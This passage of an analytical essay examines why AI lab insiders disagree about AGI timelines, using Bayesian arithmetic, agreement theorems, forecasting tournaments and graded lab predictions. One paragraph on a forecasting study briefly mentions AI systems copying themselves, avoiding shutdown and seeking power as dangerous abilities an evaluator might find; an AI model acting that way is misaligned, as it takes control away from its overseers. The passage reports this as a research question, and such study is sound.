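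This concerns the route to automated research, and insiders who agree on the route can still differ widely on how long it will take. Field and colleagues found that predictions diverged over what would happen once AI could develop AI by itself. One current lab researcher compared that moment to an event horizon, beyond which he couldn't picture the result. A second expected the change to be "much more gradual". A third said that AI might automate research and that this might turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

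Field and colleagues withheld employers' names to protect the participants, so readers can't tell whether those three people share an employer, or whether any two of the seven had seen the same models. Readers can use the study to compare labs with universities, but not to measure how much people within one lab disagree.

It also can't show that private knowledge is why lab researchers see a clearer path. One former lab researcher did give a reason of that kind, saying that people inside the labs have "first-person experience of how fast things have gone" and remember earlier sceptical arguments that failed. Other participants gave explanations that don't involve private knowledge. They said that believers tend to join labs, and that labs encourage talk of self-improving AI while academics can look foolish for raising it.

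Some of the contrast may come from how Field and colleagues recruited participants. They contacted authors who had defended or criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and asked participants to recommend others who might disagree with them. These methods are sensible for collecting arguments, but they make the sample a poor guide to how common each view is, and only 14% of those invited took part. The first author drew up the categories alone, and the researchers did not measure whether a second person would have sorted the transcripts the same way. Four people are also far too few to show how leaving a lab changes someone's beliefs.

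### Splitting the disagreement

Someone who had forecasts from several people at each of several labs could measure how much of the disagreement is between colleagues. The usual method is to square each forecast's distance from the overall average, add up the squares, and split the total into a part from differences within labs and a part from differences between labs.

In an invented example, three people at lab A expect AGI in 2, 4 and 9 years, and three at lab B expect it in 3, 6 and 12. Lab A's average is 5 years, lab B's is 7, and the average of all six is 6.

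- **Total:** the squared distances from the overall average of 6 are 16, 4 and 9 for lab A and 9, 0 and 36 for lab B, which add up to 74.
- **Within labs:** the squared distances from each lab's own average are 9, 1 and 16 for lab A and 16, 1 and 25 for lab B, which add up to 68.
- **Between labs:** each lab's average is one year from the overall average, which adds 1 for each of the six people, or 6.

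So 68 of the 74 units of squared disagreement, or 92%, are within labs. If the labs pooled their secrets and this closed the whole gap between their averages but changed nothing else, that 92% would remain. The secrets could still be valuable, since a result that everyone at lab A knows could have shortened all three of their forecasts equally.

The same six forecasts can give a very different result if the forecasters are grouped into labs differently. If lab A's staff say 2, 3 and 4 years and lab B's say 6, 9 and 12, the total is still 74, but only 20 of that lies within labs and the other 54, or 73%, lies between them. A reader who saw the forecasts without the employers' names couldn't tell the two cases apart. This is the difficulty with the seven lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed.

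Six people would be too few in practice. There are ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, and the average share between groups across all ten is 20%. If the labs had no effect on anyone's views, chance alone would produce the 73% result one time in ten. A real survey would need many more people from each lab and the same definition of AGI for everyone. Otherwise some of the spread within each lab would come only from colleagues understanding the question differently, as happened at Anthropic.

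If a large share of the disagreement were within labs, secrets held by different labs couldn't explain that share, except where a lab hides results from its own staff. A large share between labs would be harder to interpret. Lab A might have an unpublished result that shortened everyone's timeline there, but people with short timelines might also have chosen to work there, or new recruits might have come to think like their colleagues. All three explanations would produce the same numbers, and only the unpublished result would give an outsider a reason to trust lab A's forecasts more.

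### What people who change labs could reveal

People who move between labs could help separate these explanations. In the earlier example, two leaders both put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, until one lab's secret raised its leader's estimate to 80% and the other lab's secret lowered its leader's to 20%. If a researcher left the optimistic lab for the pessimistic one, she couldn't tell her new colleagues what she knew, but she could still use it in her own forecast.

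If secrets caused the gap, she will soon know both labs' secrets, and her forecast should fall from 80% to about 50%. If she is mainly adopting her colleagues' opinions, it should keep falling towards 20%. If she moved because she already agreed with the pessimistic lab, her forecast was probably near 20% before she left and should hardly change when she arrives. Her forecast after leaving the industry would also be informative, because she would keep what she had learned, while her colleagues' influence would probably fade.

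In practice, her knowledge of her old lab would go out of date within months, and shares in her new employer might give her a financial reason to sound more optimistic. Anonymous forecasts she made just before the move and several months after it would be more useful than interviews about why she changed her mind.

The best-known people who changed jobs are poor test cases. Amodei kept his view of scaling when he left OpenAI, and LeCun kept his view of LLMs when he left Meta. But each left to found a company and chose colleagues to work on his own ideas, so he had little reason to adopt their views.

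Ordinary researchers would be better test cases. Anthropic and Meta have each hired whole teams that worked on reasoning models elsewhere, and those people saw two labs' unpublished work within a short time. Each of them could give a forecast with a date and a probability without revealing anything confidential.

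## Why shared evidence can leave people apart

The same evidence can change two people's minds a great deal and leave them exactly as far apart as they were. This is a problem for the argument from insiders' disagreement. Suppose a survey of researchers who had moved between labs found that people with the same unpublished results still gave dates for AGI that were years apart. Anyone who accepts the argument would conclude that the results don't settle the question, because decisive information would have brought the researchers together.

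### One result and two forecasts

Take the claim that current methods will reach AGI by 2030. One researcher at a frontier lab, the believer, gives it odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Her colleague, the sceptic, gives it odds of 1 to 20, a little under 5%. Both then see the same private result. They agree that the lab had a 75% chance of getting such a result if the claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false, so the Bayes factor is 75 divided by 15, or 5. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

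posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The believer's odds rise from 4 to 1 (80%) to 20 to 1 (95%), and the sceptic's rise from 1 to 20 (5%) to 5 to 20 (20%). The sceptic now thinks the claim is about four times as likely as before, and the believer's doubt has fallen by about three-quarters. They are still 75 percentage points apart, as they were before the result.

| Bayes factor | Believer | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
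|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 80% | 5% | 75 |
| 2 | 89% | 9% | 80 |
| 5 | 95% | 20% | 75 |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 49 |
| 180 | 99.9% | 90% | 10 |

Evidence that doubles both people's odds widens the gap between their probabilities, because it adds nine points to the believer's and only four to the sceptic's. The believer's odds remain 80 times as high as the sceptic's, since both are multiplied by the same number. The percentages come together only when the believer's is already close to 100%.

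The sceptic needs evidence that multiplies their odds by 180 to reach 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. A result that strong might have a 90% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 0.5% chance if it is false. It is hard to think of a single experiment that could produce such a result, except one on a system that was already nearly AGI.

Evidence against the claim would have narrowed the gap much more. If the result had been five times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true, the believer would have fallen to 44% and the sceptic to 1%, leaving them 43 points apart. The believer's odds were less extreme than the sceptic's, so the evidence would have moved her probability further. Whether evidence brings two people closer together can therefore depend on which of them it favours.

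Before they see the result, each expects it to move the other towards their own view. The believer gives the lab a 63% chance of success, so she expects the sceptic's estimate to rise, on average, from 5% to about 13%. The sceptic gives the lab only an 18% chance, so he expects the believer's estimate to fall, on average, from 80% to about 61%. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved more generally that, under certain conditions, two people with different priors each expect better information to move the other towards their own prior. Two insiders can therefore both be sincere, but wrong, in predicting that the next model will settle their argument.

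### How much a sceptic's doubt can prove

An outsider who knows a sceptic's odds before and after he saw the evidence can calculate how strong the evidence was, because the Bayes factor is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. If the sceptic started at odds of 1 to 20 and ended at a probability of 20% or less, his posterior odds are at most 1 to 4, so the Bayes factor was at most 5.

If he started at 1 to 200, though, the factor could have been as high as 50. A factor of 5 would move someone with even odds to 83%, and a factor of 50 would move them to 98%. The sceptic says 20% in both cases, so an outsider who doesn't know his prior can't tell whether he has seen moderately good or nearly conclusive evidence. The bound is tight only if the sceptic started out open-minded. If he started at zero, no bound exists, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

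The size of a disagreement also puts no bound on the strength of the shared evidence. An outsider who hears only the final figures of 95% and 20% can work out that the believer's odds are about 80 times the sceptic's. But shared evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, so this ratio would be the same however strong the evidence was. The pair might have seen no useful evidence and started at 95% and 20%, or seen evidence that multiplied their odds by 500 and started at about 4% and 0.05%. The outsider has to know at least one person's prior to learn anything about the factor.

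Even if the sceptic's prior is known, the bound applies only to the combined effect of everything he has learned since. Suppose he saw a success that was 20 times as likely if the claim is true, then a failed experiment that was four times as likely if it is false. The combined factor is 5, and he ends at 20%. An observer who knew only his prior and his final estimate couldn't tell that he had seen evidence with a factor of 20. This matters for frontier labs because their secrets include disappointments, such as the limits of reinforcement learning that Shlegeris believes OpenAI's staff knew about early.

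Nadella's prior is unknown, so Hassabis is a better sceptic to use here. Suppose his odds on AGI by the end of 2030 were at least 1 to 4 in May 2023, and the 50% (even odds) he gave at Davos in January 2026 referred to the same date. Then everything he learned in between, including Google DeepMind's private results, multiplied his odds by at most 4.

The 2023 figure is the weak input to the calculation, because he gave no probability then. If the 50% covered the next ten years instead, his odds on 2030 were lower, which lowers the bound. He also shortened his forecast sharply later in 2026, so he may have seen stronger evidence by then. The calculation covers only what Google knew, but it limits the strength of Google's evidence far more tightly than anything Nadella said does for OpenAI's.

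### The same calculation with dates

Lab leaders usually give dates, so a version of the model for dates is useful. People tend to think about the time remaining in proportions, so the step from 2 years to 4 feels about as large as the step from 10 to 20. The model therefore uses the logarithm of the number of years remaining. Each person's beliefs about that logarithm form a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread, *p*, for everyone but a different centre for each person.

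Now they all see one signal, such as a trend in a lab's internal tests that points to AGI in a certain number of years. The signal has a spread of its own, *s*, which measures how far wrong it tends to be. By Bayes' rule, each person's new centre is a weighted average of their old centre and the signal:

new centre = (*s*² × old centre + *p*² × signal) ÷ (*p*² + *s*²)

When one person's new centre is subtracted from another's, the date the signal points to cancels out, leaving the old gap multiplied by *s*²/(*p*² + *s*²). How much closer people get therefore depends only on how reliable the signal is compared with how sure they already were.

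Suppose one person's median forecast is 4 years, another's is 25, and the shared signal points to 10. If both give the signal the same weight as their prior (*p* = *s*), their medians move to 6.3 and 15.8 years, which halves the gap on a log scale.

| Spread of the signal | Logarithmic gap multiplied by | 4 years becomes | 25 years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times that of the priors | 0.9 | 4.4 | 22.8 |
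| Equal to that of the priors | 0.5 | 6.3 | 15.8 |
| One third that of the priors | 0.1 | 9.1 | 11.0 |

Suppose each person is about two-thirds sure that their median is right to within a factor of two. The person with the short timeline starts with a likely range of 2 to 8 years, and the other starts with 12.5 to 50. A signal that is also right to within a factor of two about two-thirds of the time changes the ranges to 3.9 to 10.3 years and 9.7 to 25.8. It would be remarkable for a lab to have a forecasting method as good as the considered judgement of its best-informed people, yet even then the two ranges would barely overlap. To bring the medians within 10% of each other, the signal's spread would have to be less than a quarter of the spread of either person's prior.

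The two people also move in opposite directions, one adding 2.3 years and the other removing 9.2, although they agree completely about what the signal means. Amodei's dates have moved slightly later since 2024 while Hassabis's have come much closer, but this alone doesn't show that one of them misread what happened.

How far evidence moves someone depends on their confidence as well as their starting date. If the person with the 25-year median had a spread half as large, the same signal would move the median only to 20.8 years. This is the open-mindedness problem again, since an outsider who hears "25 years" doesn't learn how firmly the speaker holds that view.

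More signals shrink the logarithmic gap further. When *p* equals *s*, nine independent signals of the same quality reduce it to a tenth of its original size. Several famous theorems generalise this idea, and people sometimes cite them to argue that informed, rational people must end up agreeing.

### When rational people must agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who start with the same prior and then learn different things. He proved that if their posteriors are *common knowledge*, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

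To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the believer's posterior is 95%. Then it is 95% in every situation that the two jointly regard as possible, so its average over those situations, weighted by their shared prior, is 95%. If it is also common knowledge that the sceptic's posterior is 20%, the same average must be 20%, which is a contradiction.

Aumann illustrated the result with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. The one who got heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and the other puts it at one-third. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half.

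Now suppose they make four tosses each, and one gets three heads while the other gets one. Their figures are again two-thirds and one-third. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may give more weight to their own tosses, and they may still disagree after exchanging figures once. Aumann's theorem implies that they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised figures. Lab leaders on a conference panel are in a similar position, because they tell each other their forecasts without saying how much evidence the forecasts are based on.

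Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied two people who keep announcing their probabilities and revising them after hearing each other's. If the two start from a common prior and each could have learned only a finite number of things, they always reach agreement, but they can repeat the same conflicting probabilities any number of times first. The probability they agree on can also differ from the one they would have reached by showing each other their evidence, though this is rare.

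Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis went further in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). They proved that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation between people with a common prior. The exception is an exchange in which one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, one person says 3/4 and the other says 1/4. Both repeat themselves, the first says 3/4 once more, and then the second agrees. The repetitions are informative because the speaker would have announced certainty in some other situations, and hearing the old figure again rules those out.

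Two lab leaders could therefore repeat their dates for three years even if they started with the same prior, are both rational, and have strong evidence, since they might be partway through a long exchange. This is far-fetched as a description of real executives, who seldom give exact probabilities and almost certainly don't share a prior. But it shows that little follows from public disagreement without further assumptions.

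In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about people who have different priors but see the same endless stream of data, whereas Aumann's theorem is about people who share a prior but have different information. The main condition, explained in QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions*, is that neither person gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Each person then gives probability one to the two people's forecasts of the whole future eventually merging.

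LeCun's claim that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence would break this condition if he meant it literally, because no results could then raise his probability above zero. Presumably he would admit some small chance. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that the condition already assumes a good deal of agreement and that rationality doesn't require it. They also point out that the theorem concerns what each person expects and doesn't guarantee that the two people's opinions will merge in every possible world.

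Even when opinions merge, the process can take a long time. QuantEcon simulated a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, watched by a sceptic who at first expects 11% heads and an optimist who at first expects 89%. It measured their disagreement as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the future sequence of tosses. This difference starts at 0.99 and is still 0.23 after 600 tosses, although by then their probabilities of heads on the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. By QuantEcon's approximation, reducing the disagreement to 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses. A frontier lab will produce only a few generations of models before 2030, and the results from each are far from independent.

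The theorem also doesn't guarantee agreement before a claim's deadline. Two researchers could satisfy all its conditions, disagree until December 2030 about whether AGI will arrive by then, and agree only once they see whether it has. Outsiders want to know whether insiders' evidence can settle the question before the deadline.

### Where different priors come from

Aumann's theorem requires a common prior, and economists have long argued about whether people should have one. According to Aumann, the game theorist John Harsanyi held that rational people who had always received the same information would have the same probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. But he didn't consider this conclusive, because they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Morris (1995) asked why economists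 had accepted that people can have their own preferences but been so reluctant to accept that they can have their own probabilities.

A believer and a sceptic who attribute their disagreement to different priors still have to explain why their priors differ. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued that this explanation limits what they can rationally believe. He imagined two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who attribute this to their priors. Hanson required these priors to meet a condition he called *pre-rationality*: each astronomer's prior must match what that astronomer would believe after starting with no view about which prior they would get, and then learning which one they got.

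To meet this condition, each astronomer must believe that he would have had a prior favouring a finite universe only when a finite universe was more likely. He must also believe that the other astronomer's prior is connected with the truth only where it happens to follow his own. Neither can believe this if he thinks their priors came from ordinary genetic inheritance, since genes for optimism don't depend on the size of the universe.

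The same applies to the two researchers. If the believer thinks AGI by 2030 would be just as likely had they been born with each other's priors, then by Hanson's condition their priors must be the same. So she can't attribute the difference to her optimistic temperament and keep her 80% estimate.

She might reply that temperament has nothing to do with it, and that she watched GPT-2 learn things nobody had trained it to do while her colleague was working on robots. That would be a good answer, but it changes the explanation for their disagreement. Her 80% is a prior only in relation to the new result, and she reached it by updating on years of earlier evidence. She could describe that evidence to him, and he might change his mind. Amodei's 2017 essay on scaling and Legg's 2011 forecast are both priors in a 2026 argument, but both men had reasons for them at the time. So when insiders disagree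 because of their priors, some of the disagreement may come from old evidence that they never shared.

The forum post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's argument interesting but "not clearly right". Nobody has ever held beliefs before having a prior, and it isn't obvious that people must be able to justify their actual beliefs from that imaginary position. A determined believer could also meet Hanson's condition by insisting that the process that produced her prior really was better at tracking the truth. Hanson showed that she would have to believe this, but he didn't show that she is wrong.

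### Disagreement about what evidence means

In the earlier examples, the believer and the sceptic agreed on the Bayes factor. In practice people often disagree about it, and then their views may not converge even as modestly as they did in those examples.

Suppose the lab's new model completes a large software project on its own. The believer thinks this had a 90% chance of happening by now if current methods will reach AGI by 2030, and a 30% chance if they won't. The result therefore triples her odds that they will, from 4 to 1 (80%) to 12 to 1 (92%). The sceptic thinks the chance was 60% either way. He argues that a program can check code automatically, so labs were likely to succeed at coding whether or not their methods would work for tasks that nobody can check. He stays at 5%, and the gap between them grows from 75 percentage points to 87.

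Both did the arithmetic correctly and took the result into account, but they disagree about how coding relates to everything else. Amodei and LeCun disagree in a similar way about how far success with language and code carries over to the rest of intelligence.

Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, found signs that financial professionals interpret the same public news differently. Most models of trading at the time assumed that everyone interprets such news identically. Analysts at stockbroking firms revised their earnings forecasts in ways that seemed inconsistent with this assumption. Kandel and Pearson also found a relation between trading volume and share prices around public announcements that the assumption couldn't explain. The analysts were forecasting company earnings, which are much better defined than the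 arrival of AGI.

The same fact can also move two people's estimates in opposite directions. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts assess an election with two candidates from each party. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning and the other gives it 58%. They then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert thinks that party chose its weaker candidate and lowers the estimate to 33%, while the second thinks it chose its stronger one and raises the estimate to 67%. Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence pushes people apart in this way exactly when the Bayes factor is below 1 for the person with the lower probability and above 1 for the person with the higher one.

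Something similar may be happening with reinforcement learning, where the steady gains encouraged Amodei and their rising cost discouraged Ord. They were looking at different data, so the example is imperfect, but one curve could support both readings.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that more data may not settle what the evidence means, even when people are only slightly unsure about it. To apply their model to AI, suppose a lab gives its models a very long series of new tests. The believer is 99% sure that the models will pass about 80% of them if the claim is true and about 20% if it is false, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The sceptic is just as sure of 70% and 30%. Each leaves a 1% chance that the pass rate has nothing to do with AGI and could be anything.

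The pass rate settles at 80%. This multiplies the believer's odds by nearly 2,000, and she becomes almost certain. The sceptic expected either 70% or 30%, and 80% fits neither, so he concludes that the tests are uninformative and returns to 5%. If the rate had settled at 70%, his confidence would have risen to 99% and hers would have stayed at 80%. Both now expect the models to pass about 80% of future tests, but they still disagree about AGI, and no number of further tests will change that.

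In the version Acemoglu and colleagues worked through, two people with priors of one-third and two-thirds stay at least about a third apart forever. Before seeing the evidence, each is nearly certain that he or she will learn the truth and that the other will not.

The sceptic's reaction can be justified, even if it looks like an excuse. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with three papers in it impresses her, and one with five impresses her more. If a candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Likewise, someone who sees a model pass almost every test may reasonably wonder whether its developers trained it on the answers.

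Their result depends on how likely people think surprises are. In one family of examples, disagreement persists if people think very surprising pass rates are rare but not extremely rare, and it disappears if they think the probability of such rates falls as fast as in a bell curve. Beliefs can also stay close for a long time before separating again, so a period of agreement among insiders wouldn't prove that they had settled what their evidence means.

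A simpler obstacle is that one number can't determine two unknowns. A test score may reflect a model's general ability, how closely its training resembled the test, or both. Loh and Phelan (2017), in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, showed that when data are too simple to identify everything that produced them, people with different priors can see the same unambiguous data and disagree forever, and their disagreement can grow as the data accumulate. A believer would attribute rising scores mostly to ability, a sceptic would attribute them mostly to training that resembled the test, and each new score would make both more confident.

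### Telling priors from interpretation

After the software project, an outsider hears that the believer is at 92% and the sceptic at 5%. The believer's odds of 12 to 1 are 240 times the sceptic's odds of 1 to 20. Their prior odds differed by a factor of 80 and their readings of the result by a factor of 3, which multiply to 240. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, priors account for 80% of the disagreement and interpretation for 20%.

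Interpretation accounts for more of the disagreement as results accumulate. If three more projects succeeded, and the believer gave each an independent factor of 3 while the sceptic gave each a factor of 1, interpretation would contribute a factor of 81 in total, slightly more than the priors. The believer shouldn't treat the projects as independent, because a model that can finish one can probably finish the others. Still, insiders who have seen similar results for years could disagree mainly because they interpret them differently, even if their priors were far apart.

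An outsider needs more than final forecasts to tell whether two people differ in their priors or in how they read the evidence. One way is to collect each person's probability before and after a particular result and compare the changes in odds. If both people multiplied their odds by the same number, they read the result alike and only their priors differ. People may misremember what they used to think, so they should record the first probability before they see the result.

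It would be better still to ask people for two probabilities before a result is known: how likely the result is if AGI will arrive by 2030, and how likely it is if AGI won't. A believer and a sceptic could give the same two answers despite their different priors. Someone who had said in advance that the result was three times as likely in one case as in the other would also find it harder to decide afterwards that it never mattered.

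When the evidence is secret, an outsider can still ask an insider what he would conclude if he saw it all. A blogger at Econlib (2008) asks this of opponents who, he grants, have seen much more evidence than he has. An honest believer who knew the sceptic's views might answer that the sceptic would move to 13% if he accepted her factor of 3, and would not move at all if he didn't. That answer would reveal roughly how strong she thinks the evidence is without disclosing any of it.

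The distinction is useful because experiments can help resolve a disagreement over interpretation. If the believer and the sceptic differ on whether skill at coding carries over to tasks that nobody can check automatically, a lab can train one model heavily on code, leave a similar one without that training, and have people judge both on planning or writing. The results might move the sceptic's factor above 1 or the believer's towards 1. Resolving a difference in priors takes evidence about AGI itself, or a long conversation about where the priors came from.

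### Which inferences are valid

Decisive information leads the people who have it to agree only if they interpret it the same way and it is strong enough to overcome the prior of the most sceptical among them. Under those conditions, an insider's continued doubt that AGI is near, after seeing a lab's evidence, limits how strong that evidence can be. Outsiders can infer, for instance, that the lab has nothing close to a proof, meaning a result that would almost never occur unless AGI were near. A result 2,000 times more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't would take even someone who started at odds of 1 to 200 to 91%.

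If the sceptic reads the evidence differently from the believers, his doubt puts an upper limit only on how strong he thinks it is. If he gives coding results a factor of 1, he will stay at 5% however many of them he sees. An outsider who inferred from this that the results were worthless would be adopting his view of coding. Counting the believers and sceptics at a lab doesn't help either, because the count doesn't settle whether coding skill carries over to other work.

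Wide disagreement also does not show that priors matter more than private evidence. It takes experiments to find out how much real forecasters respond to shared evidence.

The clearest error in the argument from insiders' disagreement is the step from "not decisive for them" to "not decisive for anyone". Suppose the lab's evidence multiplied everyone's odds by 20. The believer would be at 99% and the sceptic at 50%, and on a panel they would sound as if nothing had been settled. An outsider who started at even odds and saw the same evidence would be at 95%.

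## Tests of what extra information does for forecasters

No published experiment seems to have compared forecasters who were shown a frontier lab's secrets with forecasters who were not. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of information and from AI forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

### Eight weeks of shared study

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, while the 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement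 had recommended the concerned participants.

For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but that measure overstates the convergence. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end, a reduction of only 8% on a logarithmic scale. The discussion doesn't explain all of that change either, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

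Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they didn't disagree simply because they had misunderstood each other. They looked for *cruxes*, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

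Information that changes a forecast only slightly on average can still change it a lot in some cases. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a concerned participant whose estimate is 25% and who thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. She therefore has a one-in-five chance of learning something with a Bayes factor of about 5, and otherwise she learns very little. A lab's secrets could be similar, with mostly unremarkable results and an occasional one that should change a forecast a great deal.

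The two sides usually differed on which questions mattered most. Concerned participants wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI system seeking power. Both groups said they would learn a lot from finding out whether their own peers had changed their minds.

This is evidence against the assumption that information makes people agree, and it fits the reasons already given for why shared evidence may not. But the participants shared only arguments and public material, and the researchers had picked them because they disagreed. The subject was also catastrophe rather than timelines. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed far more about when AI would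 displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned.

### Information and noise

A forecaster may fail because she knows too little or uses what she knows badly. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model to distinguish these causes. *Bias* is a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. *Information* is the part of a forecaster's judgement that varies with the outcome, and *noise* is the part that varies for unrelated reasons.

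A game illustrates the model. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. The table also shows each forecaster's average squared error, where lower is better.

| What the forecaster knows or believes | Forecasts | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the tosses | Always 25% | 0.1875 |
| The result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| The result of the first toss, but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.13 |
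| The result of the first toss, plus an unrelated toss that she takes for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.25 |

The forecaster in the last row has real inside information, but she does worse than the one who knows nothing because she treats an irrelevant fact as relevant and becomes certain when she shouldn't be. People at frontier labs face the same danger, because they constantly see internal test scores, half-finished experiments and gossip. Some of this bears on when AGI will arrive, but much of it probably doesn't.

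Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a four-year forecasting tournament on world affairs sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training forecasters in probability, putting them in teams, and picking out the best performers had all improved accuracy. Each method worked mainly by reducing noise, even the training, which was meant to reduce bias. A follow-up study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), found that simple averaging of several people's forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise.

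None of the three methods gave anyone secret material, so the study doesn't measure what secrets would have added, or show that information matters less than noise. Teams did share what they knew, and according to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blogger's summary of the results, teamwork both improved information and reduced noise when the event was close.

The model also needs many forecasts from the same people. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, "arguably impossible", to separate noise from bias in forecasts of a single event. AGI's arrival would be a single event, so nobody can use the model on the dates Amodei and Hassabis give for it. The model could work on a few dozen smaller questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, if lab staff and outsiders both answered them.

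### Analysts with classified reports

The same tournament led to a famous claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified reports. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) went back to the underlying study, by Goldstein and colleagues, and found that it showed something else. If true, the claim would be the best available evidence that good judgement can outweigh private knowledge.

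Analysts had forecast by trading in an internal prediction market. Goldstein and colleagues compared that market with several ways of combining forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a public team in the tournament. The most accurate combination beat the analysts by roughly 30%. It gave more weight to people with good track records and relevant expertise, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. A reader pointed out that this combination drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no pool of superforecasters alone.

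When the public forecasters used a prediction market, as the analysts did, the two groups were about equally accurate. A plain average of the public's forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 30% difference therefore came from a better way of combining forecasts. Goldstein and colleagues had also chosen the winning method after seeing the results, though they replied that several other methods came within 2% of it.

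The tie between the two markets is still interesting because access to classified material gave the analysts no visible advantage. One possible reason is that the questions covered the whole world, while analysts specialise. One commenter imagined an expert on the Horn of Africa trying to predict the price of the rouble, with no secret information relevant to the question. The same commenter cited experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret, so analysts may have had useful material but trusted it too much. It is hard to choose between these explanations because much about the analysts' market is classified.

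A lab's secrets bear more directly on the question of AGI than most classified reports did on the tournament's questions. technicalities and colleagues also guessed, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might help more in a technical field such as machine learning. Some evidence suggests that general forecasting skill isn't enough in that field. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave an average probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that later occurred. But the experts in that tournament also badly underestimated progress.

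### Two predictions from inside the labs

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. The six-month deadline passed in September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed. Redwood Research also thought the prediction had not come true, but called the situation somewhat complicated. If Amodei meant only Anthropic's own code, he was roughly right, judging by his later claim about "many teams" there.

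Amodei's six-month forecast of the share of the world's code that AI would write should have been an easy test for private knowledge. Few people knew more than he did about the next coding models, and labs tend to be about six months ahead of the public. His knowledge of the models may well have been accurate, but that share also depends on how fast programmers elsewhere change their habits, and a lab has no special knowledge of that.

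Four of the five predictions the Ledger had settled by September 2026 were wrong. The wrong ones included Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and one by Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who doesn't work at a lab, had backed it in a bet. But the Ledger picks the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. Todd's broader scoring, described earlier, found lab leaders only slightly too optimistic.

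OpenAI did better with its goal of an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI effort for each day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day.

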